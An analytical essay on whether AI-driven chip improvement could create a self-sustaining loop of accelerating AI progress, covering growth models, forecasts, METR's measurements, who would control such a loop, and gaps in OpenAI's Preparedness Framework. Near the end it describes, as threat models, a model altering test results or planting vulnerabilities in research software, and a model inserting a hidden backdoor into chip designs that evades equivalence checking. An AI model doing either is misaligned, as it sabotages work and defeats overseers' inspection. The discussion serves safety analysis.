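With 200-fold headroom and b = 1, β rises from 0.25 to 0.44, and r falls from 4 to 2.3. The table's last column assumes that half of research is thought and that thought grows in proportion to computing.

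| Remaining headroom | r | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 2 |
| 200-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 50-fold | 2 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, the loop would at first be just strong enough to sustain itself, but would stop sustaining itself after chips had improved less than fourfold. That improvement would take about five years at the historical rate. The result is sensitive to b. Burtsev uses b = 2 for illustration, which, with 200-fold headroom, would lower the loop's initial strength to 0.8.

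This may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. The 200-fold limit applies to energy efficiency, and manufacturers could keep making chips cheaper after reaching it. Reversible logic or another new device could also raise the limit. In Burtsev's model, such a breakthrough increases the headroom and can restart a loop that has died out.

### From more computing to more research

So far the estimate has assumed that twice the computing gives twice the thinking. That would be roughly right if AI did all the thinking, developers used the extra computing to run more copies of the same model, and the copies worked on different things.

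Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the project, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, test them and then build on the results. The standard research equation has no such limit, since a large enough research input R makes progress arbitrarily fast.

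Trammell instead limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology for dividing and combining their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one such technology, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology being researched, growth still accelerates, but more gradually. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration but may not be sufficient. Hardware research seems especially exposed to this problem, since a wafer takes months to go through a factory.

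At present, AI mostly assists human engineers. More computing helps them mainly because developers can use it to train better models, so the strength of the loop depends on how much a better model increases research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of this for AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

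1. **Returns to AI research.** The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to about a third each year. Research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. **Capability gained from better algorithms.** Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms should help as much as doubling the training computing, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. In the units of the calculation, this is an elasticity of 6.5.
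3. **Research effort gained from capability.** There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research more than about 15% more productive.

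The observed gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which makes the software loop about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be.

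Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough.

This calibration holds the supply of computing fixed, so it doesn't measure hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues leave a model with a separate hardware sector to future work. It still gives a rough idea of how strong the link from computing to research might be. At 9% per point, the 4.5 points from doubling training computing would make engineers 1.5 times as productive, an elasticity of about 0.56. If hardware engineers gained as much, the strength of the hardware loop with 200-fold headroom would be 2.3 × 0.5 × 0.56, or about 0.6.

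Hardware engineers have probably gained much less. If AI shortened the development of Jalapeño from ten months to nine, which is consistent with the report that it saved weeks, design work became about 11% more productive. Spreading that gain over the same 16 points gives an elasticity of about 0.04 and a loop strength of only about 0.05.

Full automation could make the link much stronger, because better chips would allow both more copies and better ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a one-point improvement in a model is worth 16 to 35% more copies of it. Doubling the computing used for training would then make each copy worth two to four of the old ones. With twice as many copies as well, the elasticity would be 2 to 3. But better models are often larger, so each copy may need more computing to run. The estimates also combine two separate studies and are out of date.

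The next table puts these assumptions together. The strength is the product of the three columns before it.

| Assumptions | r | Share of research that is thought | Response of thought to computing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical returns, no discounts | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Half of research is equipment | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Also 200-fold headroom | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| AI assists, with gains like those Anthropic's engineers report | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
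| AI assists, with gains like Jalapeño's | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| AI does all the thinking, with more and better copies | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 |

While AI only assists engineers, the hardware loop looks too weak to sustain itself, even with generous assumptions about how much AI helps. With full automation, the loop could plausibly pass the threshold of 1, but not if thought's share is lower or the physical limit is closer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is more optimistic, giving a probability of about 65% that the chip technology loop would be enough by itself.

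Improvements also have to reach a product before they can feed back into research. Burtsev includes a separate factor for the share of the potential gain that survives testing and integration. If engineers used only 60% of AI's improvements, every strength in the table would be 40% lower.

### Hardware and software together

The hardware loop doesn't have to be self-sustaining on its own, because software is improving too. Better algorithms get more thought out of the same chips, and AI researchers can use that thought to improve both algorithms and chips. Better chips can also support research on both.

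*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, which can include hardware. The model has a technological loop, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

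With several technologies, the general test uses a matrix of each technology's effect on progress in each of the others, because adding up the loops that return to just one of them is no longer enough. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a combined improvement in all the technologies grows on each pass through the network.

If doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps research as much as doubling the performance of chips, the strengths of the software and hardware loops add up. The software calibration gives 0.6, and the equivalent hardware estimate is also 0.6. Neither loop could sustain itself alone, but together they could, with a combined strength of 1.2. With a hardware strength of 0.05, the total stays at about 0.6, which is too low. But even a fairly weak hardware loop could push the total past the threshold if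 the software loop were already close to it.

The same reasoning applies to companies. The hardware loop runs through AI developers, chip designers, EDA toolmakers and factories, and none of them controls all of it. Suppose three companies each get a strength of 0.5 from their own improvements and 0.3 from the improvements of each of the other two. No company could sustain acceleration alone, but together the three could, because the network has a strength of 1.1. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI laboratories that share their advances.

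In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with just 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This suggests that hardware research could contribute to explosive growth long before AI could do all of it. But full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption than 5% automation elsewhere. They also found that bottlenecks didn't change the result if further tasks were automated fast enough. In the example of a project split between thinking and experiments, AI and robots would have to take over the experiments before those limited progress.

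Hardware may also be necessary for the software loop to continue. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it any further has no effect. AI researchers could go on improving the algorithms and gain nothing until they had more chips. The evidence may have another explanation, however. Researchers may have focused on algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more computing.

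More chips can also come from the economic loop, in which AI companies sell a model, buy more computing with the income and train a better model. If spending on training computing rises in proportion to income, this loop sustains itself when each point on the capabilities index raises income by more than about 15%. This is the same threshold as in the software calibration because the elasticity is again 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so the present growth in computing isn't yet evidence of a loop that pays for itself.

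### How delay slows a strong loop

All of these conditions determine whether progress would accelerate, but they don't determine how soon anyone would notice. An improvement in hardware helps later research only after manufacturers have produced the chips and developers have put them to use. Burtsev adds this delay to the model and calculates what happens to a small lead. Suppose an AI finds an improvement that makes chips 1% better than they would otherwise have been. If the loop is self-sustaining, the lead eventually grows to 2%, then 4%. Its growth rate z satisfies

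z + k = k × G × e^(−zτ)

where G is the strength of the loop and τ is the delay. The constant k is the technology's current growth rate multiplied by β, which for hardware is about 0.28 × 0.25, or 0.07 a year. Without any delay, z is simply k(G − 1). A delay reduces it, because the research of today benefits only from the smaller lead of τ years ago.

The table shows the time a small lead takes to double.

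| Strength of the loop | No delay | 3-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 14 years | 22 years |

Three years is a reasonable delay for a new chip design, and ten is at the short end for a new material. Even a strong hardware loop would therefore take years to have much effect. With 200-fold headroom and half of research spending going to equipment, the loop's strength was 1.1. At that strength and a three-year delay, a lead would take nearly 60 years to double, which is too slow to matter.

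A software loop can be faster than a hardware loop even if it is much weaker. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and if λ is 1, the software calibration implies a β of 1, so k is about 1.1. A software loop with a strength of 1.2 and a three-month delay then doubles a lead in about four years, while the hardware loop with a strength of 4 and a three-year delay takes more than five.

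More research effort would speed up the hardware loop, because k rises with the growth rate. In a loop with a strength of 4 and a delay of three years, ten times as much effort would shorten the doubling time from 5.6 years to 2.1. But a lead can't grow by more than a factor of G in each period of τ, however many researchers there are, so its growth rate can't exceed ln(G)/τ. The doubling time for this loop therefore can't fall below 1.5 years, or below five years if the delay is ten years. Only a stronger loop or faster production would lower these minimums.

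Slow growth in hardware could also hold back a fast software loop. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, software takes about 12 years to get from broad human-level ability to a far more capable system that needs 100 times as much computing. Computing capacity grows about 19-fold in that time. Capacity stays ahead of the software if it starts at eight times what the human-level system needs, but if it starts at only twice that need, developers have to wait for more hardware. These numbers are illustrative, and the scenario's growth rate of 28% a year is far below the recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase would take about four years.

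A self-sustaining loop would be hard to recognise in its early stages. Burtsev points out that a loop just above the threshold looks like ordinary growth, while heavy investment can produce rapid growth without a self-sustaining loop. The faster growth in computation per dollar since 2023, for example, has coincided with heavy spending by chip companies. Better evidence would come from measuring how much each new AI model raises the productivity of hardware research, and whether that gain is growing faster than the research is getting harder.

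## Forecasts of the hardware loop and the objections to them

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion concern software alone. A 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought is one of the few that also cover hardware. They treat software, chip technology and chip production as separate loops, and estimate how likely each is to produce accelerating progress and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

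### From software to factories

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research and finally chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers can record their own staff at work and generate whatever training data they need. The software loop also has the shortest delay, so a developer in a hurry gains most from automating it. Chip research is more varied, and most of the people who do it work at other companies. Chip production includes mining, transport, construction and running the factories, so it needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

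The delays increase in the same order, from about three months for software to years for new fabs. The essay bases its estimate for chip technology on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which was doubling about every 12 months. If production follows revenue, manufacturers need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. According to the essay, a factory can begin printing a new design within weeks. Finished chips take longer, apparently about five months from tape-out for Jalapeño.

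Each loop would keep running after the next one started. Forethought therefore describes three kinds of intelligence explosion: a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs more factories as well.

### The chances of acceleration

Forethought defines progress as accelerating if each step in capability, such as the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. This happens if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output, which for research means an r greater than 1. The table gives room for growth in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

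| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | 50% | – | 12 |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | 80% | 90% | 5 |

All the percentages are judgements, but some are based on more data than others. For software, Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates that doubling research inputs gives 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency, depending on the area of AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2 doublings for each doubling of thought, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include values below and above 1, so 50% is a reasonable judgement.

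For chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure in future, though still above 1, because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are approaching their physical limits. The historical data don't show how much lower the figure should be. A rough correction for equipment and physical limits puts the loop's strength at about 1.1, which is so close to the threshold of 1 that 65% looks slightly high.

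The chip production forecast has the highest probability but the least data behind it. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs would at least double the output. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has more than made up for past shortages. The logic is sound, but it assumes robots that can do every job in the supply chain, which nobody has built yet.

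Adding a loop can't make acceleration less likely, so the rise from 50% to 75% in the combined figures means a 25% chance that acceleration happens only with the help of better chips. Chip production adds another 15 percentage points, leaving a 10% chance that progress doesn't accelerate at all. If the strengths of the first two loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one was enough. The forecast of 75% makes sense if the two are likely to be strong or weak together.

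These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

### How far each loop could go

The estimated software gain of 12 orders of magnitude comes from a comparison with the brain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOPs to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess about how far software could surpass the brain, though the essay's summary gives the total as 13.

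The figure for chip technology has a firmer basis because it depends on known physics. Conventional chips could achieve about two of the six orders of magnitude, and the rest would bring chips close to the Landauer limit. Energy sets the limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much computing, and that capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude.

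Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. A thousandfold increase has corresponded to one large step in capability, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship continued, software could provide about four more steps, chip technology about two, and chip production two, or up to five with energy from space. If computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to grow by the 11 orders of magnitude assigned to the two hardware loops, chip technology and chip production.

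Forethought also suggests that effective compute might, in theory, eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. As evidence that physical production could keep up, it points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number in days. It acknowledges that the analogy is loose, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. The essay considers a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, since training a model takes months and computing power is limited.

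### Three scenarios

Forethought describes three scenarios that its authors find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, progress at first resembles that of 2020 to 2024. Improvements in software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate it, and acceleration starts only when AI and robots can also expand production. In the bumpy scenario, software improves very rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then its progress slows, and hardware later starts a second, slower acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software gains at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays so much that progress doesn't noticeably pause.

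The gradual scenario ends with progress doubling every few months or faster, which can't happen while hardware delays are as long as they are now. In Burtsev's model, even a loop with a strength of 4 needs at least 1.5 years to double a small lead if the delay is three years. The same loop could double the lead every six months only if the whole delay from idea to working chip fell to a year or less. So the later stages of all three scenarios depend heavily on whether AI can speed up manufacturing.

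### Physical experiments

Many objections start from the fact that hardware has to be built and tested. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) that self-improvement needs better hardware and real-world testing.

Forethought replies that the loop needn't run at the speed of its slowest part. AI would automate the fastest parts first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the delays in the others. The slowest parts may also contribute little. It thinks chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than basic materials science does.

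This reply works better for chip design than for manufacturing equipment. A new design can reach a data centre about a year after tape-out, and most of the work before that is done on computers. EUV lithography took decades to develop. Even with better simulation, engineers would have had to build a powerful light source and learn how it failed.

### Knowledge that isn't written down

Forethought accepts that chip engineers' unwritten knowledge is a reason to expect AI to automate chip research later than software, but doesn't treat it as a permanent barrier. Chip companies can record their work as AI developers do, and they have a strong incentive to do so. OpenAI's plan to train a model with Synopsys is a step toward this.

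A model may not need an engineer's unwritten knowledge if it can learn from its own trials. In circuit design, an AI can try thousands of variants and have software check each one. Far fewer trials are possible in a fab. In Lam Research's etching game, an algorithm did much better when an experienced engineer had started the work. Unwritten knowledge is therefore a more serious obstacle in manufacturing than in circuit design, and manufacturing also has the longest delays.

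### Diminishing returns

Another objection is that improvements get harder to find. But the historical estimate of r already includes this effect.

The objection is stronger for future progress. Forethought's six orders of magnitude include about four that conventional digital chips can't reach, and no company has a replacement ready for mass production. Researchers could achieve most of the first two and then find that the next device is as hard to develop as EUV was. A long pause before the remaining four would be consistent with the forecast's total but not its speed.

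### Dependence on single suppliers

The supply chain depends on a few companies, such as TSMC for leading AI chips and ASML for EUV machines. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan could stop the loop for years, and so could export controls. A supplier might also decide not to expand.

One reply is that concentration helps improvements spread, since a better process at TSMC is available to every company that buys from it. Another is that customers will pay to relieve a bottleneck they share, as chip makers did when they funded ASML's work on EUV, though the first products still took another seven years.

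Neither reply covers war or government restrictions, and Forethought's percentages exclude both. That exclusion is probably the biggest reason to put the real chance of a hardware-driven acceleration below 65%.

### Fast software

Software may improve so quickly that hardware hardly matters at first. If AI researchers doubled the efficiency of algorithms every month, they would have a 64-fold gain after six months, while a chip sent to the factory at the start would exist only as samples. Forethought expects software to drive most of the early progress even if AI automates chip research at the same time as software research, because the software loop would complete several cycles before the first new chips arrived.

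But faster software research increases the demand for computing, because AI agents that produce more ideas need more chips to test them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees computing as a possible constraint on its research, one that could matter more as others disappear. New chips also let researchers use software that didn't work well on the old ones. The objection is therefore persuasive about the first months or years of an acceleration, but less so about how far it would eventually go.

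### Faster and slower forecasts

Few forecasters have given numbers for the hardware loop, so most of the disagreement about speed concerns software. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. It contrasts this with Davidson's suggestion of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. The two estimates may be compatible, because if the leap is in effective compute, it amounts to about three years of recent progress in one year, which is within the range from the interviews.

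A survey reported in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) found that 23 of 25 AI experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty rated it a severe and urgent risk. Many experts therefore take the possibility seriously, but someone who says an explosion "could" happen may still consider it unlikely.

Some forecasts are slower:

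- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
- *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Even so, its median forecast for human-level general AI is only three years away.
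- Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures but none on a fourth. The change came with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. If their arrival caused the change, it could be a single shift to a faster trend rather than the start of continuing acceleration.

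### Progress since the forecast

So far, events support the predicted order. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents now contribute at many stages of research but rarely do the high-level planning. In chip design, by contrast, OpenAI says its models' optimisation work saved weeks on Jalapeño.

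The best measurement of faster software progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores, measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall conclusion, published in November 2026, is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

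Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above Greenblatt's range. Unreleased models contributed to the result, and Thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once and the trend otherwise stayed the same.

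Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal answers very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict its own estimate, because under Amdahl's law, doing half of the work 12 times as fast would speed up the whole only 1.8-fold. Hardware research would probably gain less from the same models, since more of it is spent waiting for wafers.

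METR is confident that the speed-up it found didn't come from faster growth in the computing used for training. Most of it must therefore have come from better software and data, so the finding isn't evidence of a hardware loop. A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up when AI takes over research from the period afterwards, when progress can slow again if the loop is too weak.

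METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and has no confidence in the conclusion. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

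### Who would control the hardware loop

The type of explosion affects who would hold power. In a software explosion, Forethought expects power to go to whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. A single company could get so far ahead that its leaders might use AI to stage a coup.

If progress also depended on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence, because their companies control steps that the leading AI developer can't do itself. A full-stack explosion would spread power further, to the owners of mines, power plants and construction companies. It would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Forethought suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage, partly because they may be able to make their citizens save and invest more.

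Distributing power more widely makes it harder for one group to take over, but also makes it harder to agree on limits. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed with it. AI developers could pause their own work without Nvidia's consent, but they couldn't pause the hardware loop. If chip makers kept improving and selling chips during a pause in training, developers would have much more computing power when they resumed.

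### Warning and inspection

A hardware loop would give outsiders more warning than a software loop. Fabs take years to build, and governments can watch construction sites, count shipments of machines and measure electricity use. A company can speed up its software research without producing any of these signs. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate the speed-up there, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

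Observers can learn from a company's factories how many chips it can make, but much less about how good the chips are. A company can make a redesigned chip in the same factory as the old one, so observers who track only factories would miss much of the chip technology loop until someone tested or sold the chips.

Outsiders may also be unable to inspect what AI has designed. OpenAI already worries about a related problem in software. Its November 2026 document on the safety of its GPT-6.2 models, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes how a model could alter test results or add vulnerabilities to research software. Such changes might look like ordinary work and affect the safety of later models.

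A model that writes RTL could in principle insert a backdoor into a chip, such as a circuit that turns off a security check after a rare sequence of inputs. An equivalence checker would catch this in a rewritten block by comparing it with the original, but an entirely new processor has no original. A regulator or customer usually has neither the RTL nor the specification. A company could fix a software fault with an update, but a fault in the transistors would stay in every chip already sold, and AI developers use leading chips for years.

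This danger is still theoretical, but it suggests that outside inspectors would need access to designs before tape-out, when changes are cheap, as well as to finished chips.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the capabilities that the company watches for and the safeguards each one requires. AI self-improvement is one of its three main categories, along with biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI defines it as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. The category has two thresholds:

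- **High** means that a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.
- **Critical** means fully automated AI research. The early sign is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The later sign is a model that brings about a full generation of progress, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

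Chip design appears in neither the definition nor the thresholds. A model could make chips twice as efficient without reaching either threshold, as long as it wasn't equally helpful in AI research. The later sign of Critical capability could in principle include progress from better chips, but only once those chips had been manufactured and used for training, a year or more after the design work.

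OpenAI's criteria may help explain the gap. A main category must involve severe harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added self-improvement because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and outpace human oversight. Hardware progress is slower, which leaves more time to respond. That is a reasonable case for giving hardware lower priority, but a weaker one for leaving it out, because a company can't easily withdraw chips already in thousands of data centres.

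GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. Thezvi lists the five tests that OpenAI used. Four involve training models or finding faults in failed experiments. The fifth asks the model to write a faster program for an OpenAI chip, which measures its ability to use hardware rather than design it. OpenAI has separately tested its models on designing small processors, but those results aren't among the five.

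*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would allow development to resume after a model reached the Critical threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the original thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The framework could cover hardware by tracking how much each new model shortens chip development or improves a chip's performance per watt. OpenAI already collects some of these figures for its own chips.
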